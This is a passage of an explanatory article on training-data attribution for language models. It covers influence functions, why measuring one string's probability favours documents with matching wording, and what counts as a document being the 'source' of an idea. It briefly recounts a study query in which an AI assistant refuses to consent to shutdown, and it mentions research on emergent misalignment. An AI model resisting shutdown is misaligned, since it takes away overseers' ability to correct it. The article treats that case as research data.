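# Attributing the content of generated text rather than its exact wording

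## How training-data attribution scores a document

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training data contributed to something the trained model does. Here the model is a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text, and the behaviour to explain is usually a passage it wrote. Researchers use attribution to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, choose better training data, and distinguish copying from generalisation. The main mathematical tool, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended it to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization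 with Influence Functions*.

Most of this work asks about the exact string of words that the model produced. Someone who wants to know where a statement came from usually cares about what it says, and that can be a different question. Take an invented case. A model writes "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." Its training data include two documents:

- Document A: "Cars first drove over the new crossing at Harrow in 1932."
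- Document B: "The Selwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1957."

Document A contains the fact stated in the generated sentence, while Document B has the same wording but names a different bridge and year. An attribution method could rank either one first, depending on what it measures. That measurement starts with how a language model assigns a probability to a sentence.

### From a sentence to a number

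A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

The same machinery can score a sentence that already exists. Give the model the prompt and read off the probability of "The". Give it the prompt plus "The" and read off the probability of "Harrow". Carry on to the end and multiply. Products of many small numbers become tiny, so practitioners add up logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing. With invented probabilities, and one token per word, the Harrow sentence might look like this:

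| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Harrow | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Bridge | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| opened | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| to | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| traffic | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| in | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 1932 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Whole sentence | 0.011 | −4.50 |

At every row the calculation uses the sentence's own earlier tokens, whatever the model would more probably have written there. Perhaps "was" was likelier than "opened" after "Bridge". That makes no difference to the next row, which still takes "opened" as given. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing when it happens in training: the model always gets the correct history and never its own guesses. The training loss on a document z, written L(z), is this same sum of logarithms with the sign reversed, so a low loss means that the model finds the document predictable. (Grosse and colleagues use the sum over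 tokens; others, such as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), use the average.)

The resulting −4.50 is the log-probability of one string. The sentence "Cars have used the Harrow Bridge since 1932" has its own log-probability, and the table gives no information about it.

### Choosing what to measure

Training-data attribution examines how a single number, computed from the trained model, depends on the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the rule that produces this number the measurement function. They divide machine learning into three steps: choosing the data, running a learning algorithm on it, and evaluating the resulting model. The measurement function, f, is the third step. An attribution method is a shortcut for predicting what the value of f would be if different data had been chosen.

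Grosse and colleagues set f to the log-probability of the model's completion given the prompt, which is the −4.50 in the table. This string measurement is a common choice, but the mathematics allows others. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any behaviour that can be written as a differentiable function of the model's parameters, meaning that its value changes smoothly as the parameters change and has a computable slope. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) get around this condition in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution. For behaviours that only a judge can recognise, they sample several completions, have another language model grade each one, and use the grades to weight the completions' log-probabilities.

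The choice of f and the choice of estimator are therefore separate, and a better estimator can't repair a poor f. If f measures a particular string, even a perfect estimator attributes only that string. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared three functions in its method, TrackStar: the log-probability, the log-odds, and the raw score that the model computes for each target token before turning scores into probabilities. The choice made little difference, with the share of factual queries that had a correct source sentence among the top ten results staying between 0.39 and 0.41. But all three functions use the same tokens of the same string, so the experiment shows that the scale is unimportant without testing whether a function of the content would behave differently.

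### Giving a document slightly more weight

Suppose f is settled. How much does Document A contribute to it?

Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N training documents as small as possible. Add to that average a small extra amount, ε, of the loss on one document z, and let training settle again. At the old minimum the average loss was flat, so its gradient (the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter) was zero. At the new minimum, the slope of the old average and the extra pull from z have to cancel. For a small shift δ in the parameters, the slope of the old average becomes H·δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. So H·δ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives δ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z). That shift changes f by ∇f·δ. Divide by ε and the influence score is:

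**influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)**

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in parameter space that makes the model worse at predicting z. Training on z moves the parameters the other way, hence the minus sign. ∇f is the direction that raises f. Their product is large when learning z and raising f require the same parameter changes. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, corrects for the rest of the training data, and Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. When many documents constrain a parameter, one more document barely changes it.

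A positive score means that more weight on z raises f. Each document has weight 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted change in f is −1/N times the score. The meaning of the sign varies in older papers. Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as f, so a positive score there marks a document that makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so removing a positively scored example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

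A toy model with two parameters shows what H does. The first parameter governs the stock phrase "opened to traffic in", and the second governs the link between Harrow and 1932. Suppose ∇f is (3, 1), Document B pushes the parameters by (3, 0), and Document A pushes them by (0, 2). Without H, B scores 9 and A scores 2. Now suppose thousands of other sentences constrain the first parameter, while hardly any constrain the second, so that H has 9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each score by the matching entry of H lowers B to 1 and raises A to 4. Real models do not have separate parameters for phrases and facts like this. Chang and colleagues found that even with an approximate H, many top-ranked documents largely mimicked the query's template, which is an early sign of the problem with string measurements.

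Leaving out H gives the simplest score, the gradient dot product, −∇f·∇L(z). With the string measurement, f is the loss on the completion with its sign reversed, so the score is the dot product of the query's loss gradient and the document's. One weakness is that documents with large gradients, often long ones, score highly for every query. Chang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of facts. The plain dot product put a sentence stating the fact in the top ten for 11% of queries. Scaling every gradient to the same length raised that to 36%, and TrackStar's full set of corrections raised it to 50%.

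In this formula, H has one row and one column for every parameter, so it is too big to write down for a large model, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a structured approximation called EK-FAC. The formula also requires ∇L(z) for every candidate document, and computing these gradients over a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining itself, for each query. One of their remedies is to keep only the 10,000 candidates that share the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this hides some of the most interesting cases, where a document is influential despite sharing little wording with the query. Such a filter could discard Document A before anyone computed its influence. Their other remedy is to search an unfiltered sample, computing each document's gradient once and using it for many queries.

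The score estimates how f would change if z were deleted and the model retrained from scratch. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, removing the 500 most influential training images one at a time, and the predictions closely matched the actual changes. The derivation fits large neural networks less well, because their training stops before reaching a minimum and the minimum may not be unique. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score more modestly, as the effect of nudging the trained model toward z while keeping it close to where it was.

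The accuracy of these estimates varies widely by method. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times to compare predicted with actual results for 50 queries. The rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC, 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses its gradients to save space, and 0.98 for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method. MAGIC differentiates through every step of the training run, so it needs the run's intermediate states. If a model's makers release only the final parameters, MAGIC can attribute fine-tuning but not pretraining. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the order of the data and the starting parameters, because otherwise two runs on identical data give different models, and no attribution method could trace that difference to a document. Estimation is therefore close to solved for fine-tuning, given enough computing power, but still rough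 for pretraining.

### Matching text without consulting the model

Two much cheaper methods ignore the trained model and compare the text of the query with the text of each document.

BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare ones. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues used for filtering, a shared word contributes roughly the logarithm of (documents in the corpus ÷ documents containing the word). In a corpus of a million documents, for example, 100 might contain "Harrow", 5,000 "1932", 10,000 "bridge", 10,000 "traffic" and 20,000 "opened". Words like "the" and "in" appear in nearly every document, so they add almost nothing. Document A shares "Harrow" and "1932" with the query and scores 9.2 + 5.3 = 14.5. Document B shares "bridge", "opened" and "traffic" and scores 4.6 + 3.9 + 4.6 = 13.1. A ranks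 slightly higher because it contains one rare name. If A had said "the town's new crossing" and left the name to an earlier page, it would have scored only about 5.3, well below B.

Embedding similarity replaces word counts with a second neural network, which is trained to turn texts with related meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. A document's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's. This method can match "opened to traffic" with "cars first drove over". It may also score Document B highly, since both Document B and the query are about a bridge opening.

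These baselines matter because a method that needs more computation ought to beat them at something. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, lists their neglect among the field's problems. However, they can't simply replace gradient methods. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their tests takes random pairs of documents and measures how often one method's scores predict which of the two another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same family. Across families, only the pairings of word-matching with embedding methods exceeded 0.65.

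### Checking a ranking

When methods disagree this much, something outside them has to say which is right. Three tests do most of that work.

*Retraining without the top documents* is the most direct test. Researchers delete the highest-ranked material, retrain the model, and compare the damage with that from deleting the same amount at random. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biosecurity text, removing single tokens instead of documents. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The random comparison is essential because losing any tenth of the data does some harm.

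*Recall@k* is the share of queries for which at least one known source appears among the top k results, so it can only be measured on queries whose sources are already known. In the bridge example, with A as the known source, a method passes at k = 1 only if it ranks A first. A related measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct source, so a query whose first correct source is in fourth place scores 0.25. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts from a dataset with an average of 2.5 sentences known to state each fact.

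The *tail-patch test* is a substitute for retraining at pretraining scale, where even one extra run is infeasible. Chang and colleagues take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single retrieved document with the original training settings, and record how much the probability of the target text changes. They average this change over the top ten documents for each query. The test measures a document's effect at the end of training, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it.

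Recall@k and the tail-patch test can disagree because a document can support a claim without having influenced the model. In the Wikipedia search, BM25 beat TrackStar on recall@10, 0.77 to 0.50, but lost on the tail-patch test, where its documents raised the target's probability by 0.41% and TrackStar's raised it by 0.90%. The tail-patch test's measurement function is again the probability of one exact string. A training step on Document B could raise the probability of "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932" by making "opened to traffic in" more likely, so B would pass even if it contained nothing about Harrow.

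## Why the probability of one string favours documents with the same wording

The log-probability of a sentence is a sum with one term per token, as in the table for the Harrow sentence. Its gradient ∇f, the direction that an influence method compares with every training document, is therefore the sum of the gradients of those terms. Every token contributes to ∇f, whether it states the fact or only helps to phrase it. In "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932", the words "Harrow" and "1932" specify the fact, while "opened to traffic in" is one of many ways to connect them.

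A training document's loss is also a sum over its tokens, so multiplying out the two sums turns the influence score into a sum with one term for each pair of query and document tokens. Document B ("The Selwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1957") repeats six of the query's eight words in the same order, so several terms pair a word with itself in nearly the same context. Document A ("Cars first drove over the new crossing at Harrow in 1932") has fewer such terms, though they include the ones that matter. Which document ranks higher depends on the size of each term.

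### How much weight a token gets

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score s, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For the token that actually comes next, this means log p = s − log(sum of all the exponentiated scores). Raise that token's score a little. The first term grows by the same amount, and the second grows by p times that amount, so log p rises at a rate of 1 − p. Raising the score of some other token j lowers log p at a rate of p_j, and the probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1 − p as well. Written in terms of the model's parameters:

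**∇log p = (1 − p) · (∇s − weighted average of ∇s_j over the other tokens)**

The average weights each competing token by its share of the remaining probability. The term in brackets is the direction that separates the right token from its competitors, and it is multiplied by 1 − p, the total probability the model gives to those competitors. If the model already predicts the right token with 99% confidence, the term is multiplied by only 0.01.

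This is sensible during training, since there is little to gain from relearning what the model already predicts, but it is awkward for attribution. Suppose a sentence has nine phrasing tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and one fact token with a probability of 0.9. The phrasing tokens have a combined weight of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, while the fact token has a weight of 0.1, or about 1.6% of the total.

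These probabilities are invented, but there is a reason to expect the pattern. A writer can describe the opening of a bridge in dozens of ways, so at each step several words are plausible and the model gives none of them a very high probability. But the bridge opened in only one year, so if the model has learned that year, it gives it a high probability when the sentence reaches that point.

The Harrow sentence is a milder case. Its eight tokens have a total weight of 2.85, of which "opened to traffic in" has 1.80, or 63%, while "Harrow" and "1932" together have 0.60, or 21%. Most of that 21% comes from the year, because the model gave "1932" a probability of only 0.5. The string measurement depends less on a fact when the model gives it a higher probability, so at 0.99 the year's share would have dropped from about 18% to 0.4%.

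Normalising for length doesn't help. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the usual setup for instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of prompts and answers. The loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, and LESS, a method for selecting training data, compares gradients only by their angle so that long answers don't dominate. Both steps rescale the whole gradient without changing the proportions within it. Using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the measurement function does cancel the factor, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests it as a remedy for what the paper calls token dilution.

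### What this count leaves out

The 1.6% is a share of the weights, which can differ from the share of the influence because each bracket is a vector with its own length and direction. Two phrasing tokens may pull the parameters in opposite directions and partly cancel, and a document gains influence only from the query tokens whose directions match its own gradient. If all the brackets in the ten-token sentence have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a document aligned with the fact token alone scores 0.1, while one aligned with a single phrasing token scores 0.7.

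That comparison still overstates the fact's weight, because the document's gradient contains the same factor. If the finished model predicts the fact with a probability of 0.9 in both the source document and the query, the entry for that pair in the grid has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A phrasing token with a probability of 0.3 in both places has a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So a method that uses only the final parameters may miss the source because the model learned from it so well. A method that follows the training run can identify the document from an earlier stage, when the model did not yet predict the fact well.

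Two things counteract this preference for documents with the same wording. First, the inverse Hessian shrinks directions that many documents already constrain, which probably include those associated with stock phrases. In the two-parameter example, this was enough to put Document A ahead of Document B. Second, less predictable tokens get more weight, and some facts, such as a rare surname or a figure the model has only half learned, are much harder to predict than the words around them. A fact token with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, more than any of the phrasing tokens above.

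The bias also depends on which tokens f includes. Grosse and colleagues measure only the completion, so in "The first President of the United States was George Washington", f covers just the two words of the name and none of the phrasing before it. Judging by token count, the bias should be large for a free-standing generated sentence and much smaller for a short answer to a question.

### Rewriting a sentence without changing its meaning

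The argument so far concerns a formula, and a bad approximation could create or hide the effect. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, avoided approximation. They briefly trained Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one sentence and recorded how its loss changed on a set of other sentences. They repeated this for each training sentence, starting from the original model each time. They used made-up words such as "klarbu" and "pimjon" so that the model had no earlier knowledge to draw on, and averaged the results over ten random choices of words.

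One comparison by Matelsky and colleagues separates wording from content. After training on a statement that A belongs to the set B, the model should assign a higher probability to "B contains A", which means the same thing, but not to "B belongs to A", which reverses it. Training did not enable the model to distinguish the two. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" also did not make it favour "A is bigger than C" over its opposite. The researchers summarise their results as "strong word dependence and weak meaning dependence". The model did considerably better when they put the same information in the prompt instead, so it could use the content, but a small training step did not store it in a form that carried over to other wordings.

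This is good evidence that the estimator is not the only source of the problem. But it doesn't establish how large the problem is, because the paper gives no overall figure comparing dependence on words with dependence on meaning. Several of the tests also require inference, such as chaining two facts together, and a model could fail at that while handling paraphrases well. The measurements are noisy too, and training on a sentence sometimes did not help that sentence the most. Finally, part of the result comes from averaging the loss over tokens. "B belongs to the set of A" contains the same words as the training sentence, so its loss can fall even though its claim is wrong.

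Liu and Penn (2025), in *Similarity, Transformation and the Newly Found Invariance of Influence Functions*, tested grammar alone. They collected 50 simple sentences such as "Alexander conquered Persia" and rewrote each in four ways:

- passive: "Persia was conquered by Alexander"
- cleft: "It was Persia that Alexander conquered"
- object first: "Persia, Alexander conquered"
- verb phrase first: "Conquered Persia, Alexander did"

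They mixed the rewritten sentences into Wikipedia text, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the mixture, and estimated the influence of each rewrite on the log-probability of the plain sentence. The scores of the four versions differed strongly (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵), whereas they would be about the same if influence depended only on meaning. Converted back from the compressed scale in the paper, the median influence was about 1.3 million for the passive, 2.3 million for the cleft, 3.2 million for the object-first version and 3.7 million for the verb-first version, in arbitrary units. Five of the 50 passives had negative scores, which would mean that training on the passive made the active sentence less likely. The passive is the only version that breaks up both "Alexander conquered" and "conquered Persia".

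Liu and Penn draw a more favourable conclusion, that influence functions point towards "a deeper encoding of semantics", but neither of their two reasons is very strong. The first is that influence scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the similarity of sentence embeddings. That figure pools two tasks whose scores lie far apart on both measures, so it may mostly reflect which task a score came from. Within the sentence-comparison task, the two measures ranked the grammatical forms in opposite orders, with the embeddings rating the passive as closest to the original. The second reason is that grammar made no detectable difference to how much a bare name ("Alexander") influences each version of its sentence (p = 0.983). This result doesn't show that grammar has no effect, and Liu and Penn did detect a difference when they replaced the real names with invented ones (p = 0.008).

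### The same measurement in larger models

The token sum is only part of the explanation, because a string measurement does not favour shared wording in every model. Grosse and colleagues used the same kind of measurement function on four models, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and the kind of document that ranked highest changed as the models grew.

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, all of the top 20 training passages shared short runs of tokens with the query but had little else to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top two passages shared little wording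 with the query. The first was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

Other queries showed the same pattern. A school arithmetic problem about selling hair clips returned a court ruling on the clips in an elevator hoist for the smallest model, and worked mathematics for the largest. Code for a search algorithm, with its variable names replaced by A, B and C, returned text repeating those letters for the smallest model, while the top few results for the largest included the same algorithm in another programming language.

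Translation is a harder test because it removes nearly all shared wording. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the passages' influence. Their influence on the translated queries was negligible in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

A sum over exact tokens can produce this because the sum determines only which tokens count and how much. Which documents have gradients in the same direction as those tokens depends on how the model stores information. If it handles "She" and the French "elle" with largely separate parameters, training on one has little effect on the other. If it uses a shared representation for both, training on one also changes the probability of the other.

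*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual entries of the grid. Its method replaces the inverse Hessian with sampling. It produces thousands of slightly altered copies of the trained model and checks which tokens' losses rise and fall together across the copies. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, "She" moved with "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". These examples are hand-picked, and the paper's retraining tests used an image classifier, so they don't show how often such links occur. The scores are correlations, which divide out how strongly each token reacts on its own. They show that single tokens can be linked by meaning, but when a method adds up raw influences to score a whole document, tokens with large weights can outweigh those links.

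The examples from Grosse and colleagues also need caution. They scanned only a fraction of the training data and set aside passages whose influence came from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. Some of the passages they print ranked second, third or fourth. More importantly, a passage on the same theme need not contain the same content. The desert scene, for example, contains nothing about an AI refusing to be shut down. They also restricted the calculation to the middle third of the network's layers, which gave the most abstract matches, while the upper and lower thirds favoured shared tokens. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index", the top passage from the middle layers discussed trade deficits, house prices and consumer confidence but never named the index. That passage is less useful for finding where the model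 got the fact than one that matches the wording.

Their experiments with invented facts are more telling, because there the content is under control. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Grosse and colleagues wrote a series of possible training sentences and estimated the influence of each:

- Rewordings kept their influence, as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last.
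- Changes to the meaning reduced the influence, and leaving out the name brought it close to zero.
- "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence, and deleting everything after the name made no further difference.

So the reversed sentence had influence only because it contained the string "Zorald Pfaff", and the fact in it added nothing. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same pattern. Translation did too. An English text followed by its Mandarin version had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, compared with 0.030 when the order was swapped and 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

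Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model uses its lower layers to process the words so far and its upper layers to predict the next one. On this account, a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" trains the model to recognise the name, but answering the query requires the model to produce it. They add that influence functions describe small changes around the finished model, and that a full training run might still teach a fact in both directions. The set-membership results from Matelsky and colleagues, which involved real training steps, suggest that at least short fine-tuning does not.

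### Finding the original of a rewritten text

The rewriting test in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the practical question. The paper's method adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to a single training run. In its simplest form, the method keeps a running total for each text. Each time the text comes up in training, the method adds the dot product of the text's gradient and the query's gradient, multiplied by the size of the training step. A text therefore gets credit when the model learns from it.

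Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, took a text from its training data, and had GPT-4 rewrite it to different degrees. Each rewrite then served as the query, and they recorded where the original came among about 320,000 training texts:

| Query | Data Shapley (simplest form) | Data Shapley (with interactions) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
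| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

The bottom row looks like strong evidence against a bias towards wording. The original was a Wikipedia passage about a musician recruiting a new line-up for his band, and the query was a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Word matching ranked the original below nearly 21,000 other texts, while the gradient methods ranked it in the top 0.1%.

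The heavy paraphrase is more relevant, though, since it is meant to keep the content and change the words. BM25 was the best method on it by a wide margin. Even a thorough rewrite tends to keep names and other rare terms, which BM25 weights heavily. The gradient methods ranked only about 30 to 40 of the 320,000 texts above the true original, but a reader who checks just the top ten results would not find it.

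The violinist story, however, does not repeat the content of the band's biography. A high rank for the original on that query shows sensitivity to topic, and it is unclear whether the original should rank highly at all. The four kinds of query also include no unrelated text. Plain dot products favour documents with large gradients whatever the query, so the original could have ranked highly partly for that reason. Comparing its rank for a query on an unrelated subject, such as plumbing, would test this.

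### When the evaluation uses the same string

The usual test of whether a method favours shared wording can have the same bias. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* is a clear example. Its method, DABGO, takes a sentence that the model generated and makes two copies of the model, one trained for ten steps to make the sentence more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It then ranks documents by how much their loss differs between the two copies, with the largest difference first.

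To evaluate the ranking, the paper uses a version of the tail-patch test in which the single training step covers all of the top k documents together. A fall in the generated sentence's probability counts as much as a rise. For a GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, averaged over 25 generated sentences, the relative changes in probability were:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
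| BM25 | 159.1% | 90.8% | 57.0% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 101.2% | 77.7% |
| Text embeddings | 43.5% | 55.6% | 29.9% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Random documents | 1.6% | 4.3% | 8.8% |

The paper argues that attribution should look for causal influence rather than similar wording, and uses this test for that reason. Yet BM25, a formula that only counts shared words, does best at k = 1. The paper explains this result by the heavy overlap between generated and training text on factual subjects. That is plausible, but the test can't show whether BM25's top document supplied the fact or the phrase.

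A document that teaches two words of phrasing can score higher on this test than one that teaches the entire fact, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. In the Harrow sentence, "opened" had a probability of 0.2 and "to" had 0.3. If a training step on Document B raises them to 0.3 and 0.45, the probability of the whole sentence goes up by 125%. "1932" started at 0.5, so even a step that made the model certain of the year could raise the sentence's probability by only 100%.

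The paper's own showcase example has the same ambiguity. Prompted with "Ancient Rome.", the model described ancient Rome as a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". DABGO's top result was a Wikipedia outline containing that exact phrase, which the paper presents as a successful attribution. It may well be one, but the outline matches the output in both wording and content, so the result would look the same if the method responded only to wording.

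Retraining is a better test of cause and effect, and the paper includes a small one. For four sentences generated by a model trained on literary texts, removing DABGO's top documents and retraining from scratch raised the loss on those sentences more than removing the other methods' top documents. Because this test also measures the loss on the exact strings, it corrects errors in the estimate of influence but not problems with f itself. Choosing documents by shared words doesn't guarantee success on a string-based test, either. On the literary texts, BM25 came third at k = 1, behind DABGO and text embeddings.

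### How strong the bias is

The results of these experiments vary too much for a single figure to be meaningful. For long answers in Grosse and colleagues' smallest model, the bias was strong enough to fill the top 20 with irrelevant text. In their largest model, matching by theme had mostly replaced it, but word order still determined whether a stated fact counted. The bias therefore depends partly on model size, and because those results date from 2023, current models may well share more between wordings than any of the models here. That would weaken the bias without removing its source, since a larger model also assigns higher probability to the facts it has learned, which makes 1 − p smaller.

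The choice of measured tokens probably matters as much, and researchers control it. If the prompt is "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in" and only the probability of "1932" is measured, the phrasing no longer contributes to f. Document B, which trains the model to write "1957" after "opened to traffic in", would then probably score below zero. This works when the content is in one or two identifiable tokens. In a paragraph that makes an argument, sets out a plan or tells a story, the content is spread over every sentence, so there is no single token to measure.

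## What it means for a document to be the source of an idea

Measuring content instead of exact words helps only if it is clear what the measurement should find. Someone who asks where the Harrow Bridge sentence came from might want the page the model learned the date from, a page that confirms the date, a page with a similar sentence, or the first report of the opening, and these could be four different pages.

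### Four relations that "source" can name

The page from which the model learned the date has *influence*, meaning that training without it would change the value of the measurement function f. Influence is specific to one training run and one choice of f. A model trained on other data could write the same sentence because of entirely different documents.

A page that confirms the date gives *support*, meaning that it states or entails the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution and calls influence contributive attribution. It lists three tests for support. The strictest requires the exact words, the next accepts a paraphrase that is true under the same conditions, and the loosest requires only that the claim follow from the page. None of these tests involves the model,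 so a page written years after training ended can still support the claim.

Worledge and colleagues also distinguish two ways of measuring influence. The usual way is to measure how much the loss on the original answer would change if training had left the document out. They object that a loss carries no information about meaning. The alternative is to compare the original answer with what the model would write if it were retrained without the document. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a document changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document counts as influential, because the new answer no longer supports the old one. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the document does not count. This is close to what content attribution aims to measure, but the test is all or nothing. A document that raised the probability of the right answer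 from 0.6 to 0.9 does not count if the model would have given that answer without it.

*Resemblance* is a relation between two texts, and a computer can check it without running the model. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the complete training data of the OLMo language models, about 3.2 billion documents, for word-for-word matches with a response. It keeps the longest matches with the rarest words, ranks the documents with BM25, and takes about 4.5 seconds. No gradient method comes near that scale. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it.

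Two texts can also resemble each other in content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The models' training data are not public, so the paper searches an open collection of similar text. The search can identify the kind of document that may have shaped those features, but it can't show that any particular document did, or even that the models trained on it.

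That leaves the *historical origin*, the text in which the idea first appeared. Historians of ideas sometimes set a demanding standard for claiming that one writer influenced another: the later writer must have known the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have arrived at it independently. For a language model, the first condition is easy to check if the developer publishes the training data. The second is usually impossible to establish, because a large collection of web text contains most ideas many times. The origin may also be missing from the data. A newspaper may have reported the Harrow opening in 1932 and never been digitised, while the model learned the date from a web page written eighty years later. Nothing computed from the model can show that the newspaper came first, since the order of documents in training is unrelated to the order in which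 people wrote them.

### Facts, themes, plots and methods

"Content" is ambiguous too. A fact is the simplest kind, and a faithful paraphrase of one has to keep the people, places and figures. A plot is looser, so *West Side Story* can keep much of the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* while changing the names, the city and the century. A theme, such as forbidden love, can stay the same even when the plot changes. A method of solving a problem keeps its steps but can be used with new numbers.

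What it means for a document to support an idea depends on whether the idea is a fact, a theme or a method. A reader can check whether Document A gives the year 1932. Themes are much harder to check. Grosse and colleagues found a story about a man dying in the desert among the top passages for an AI's refusal to be shut down. The story shares a theme with the refusal if the theme is wanting to stay alive, but not if it is machines resisting their makers. Methods add another complication, because a document can contain a method by describing it or by applying it to an example.

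An output usually has several kinds of content, which may come from different sources. Liu and colleagues show a generated story in the style of Tolkien that contains the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. That match might explain the phrase, but it doesn't show where the model got the plot.

### Four documents about one bridge

The relations come apart in even a simple case. Take four invented training documents and the claim that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932:

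| Document | States the fact | Made the model more likely to answer "1932" | Shares the sentence's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local history, early in training: "Cars first drove over the new crossing at Harrow in 1932." | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Guidebook, late in training: "Harrow's road bridge dates from 1932." | Yes | Hardly | Little |
| County survey: "Most of the road bridges around Harrow date from the early 1930s." | No | Somewhat | Little |
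| Document B: "The Selwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1957." | No | No | A lot |

The local history is what most people mean by a source. It contains the fact, and the model learned the fact from it.

The guidebook contains the fact just as clearly, but the model had little left to learn. Chang and colleagues have a measurement that bears on this. When they ran the tail-patch test on sentences known to state a fact, the probability of the right answer rose by 1.10% on average for facts that the model had been getting wrong, and by only 0.32% for facts it already got right. Some of that gap probably reflects the smaller room for improvement when a probability is already high. Credit also depends on an accident of ordering here. Had the model read the guidebook first, the guidebook would have taught it the date, although neither text would have been any different. (Whether an idea that many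 documents repeat has a single source at all is a problem of its own.)

The county survey influences the model's answer but does not support it. The survey gives a reason to guess a year in the early 1930s, and a model that guesses well may output 1932.

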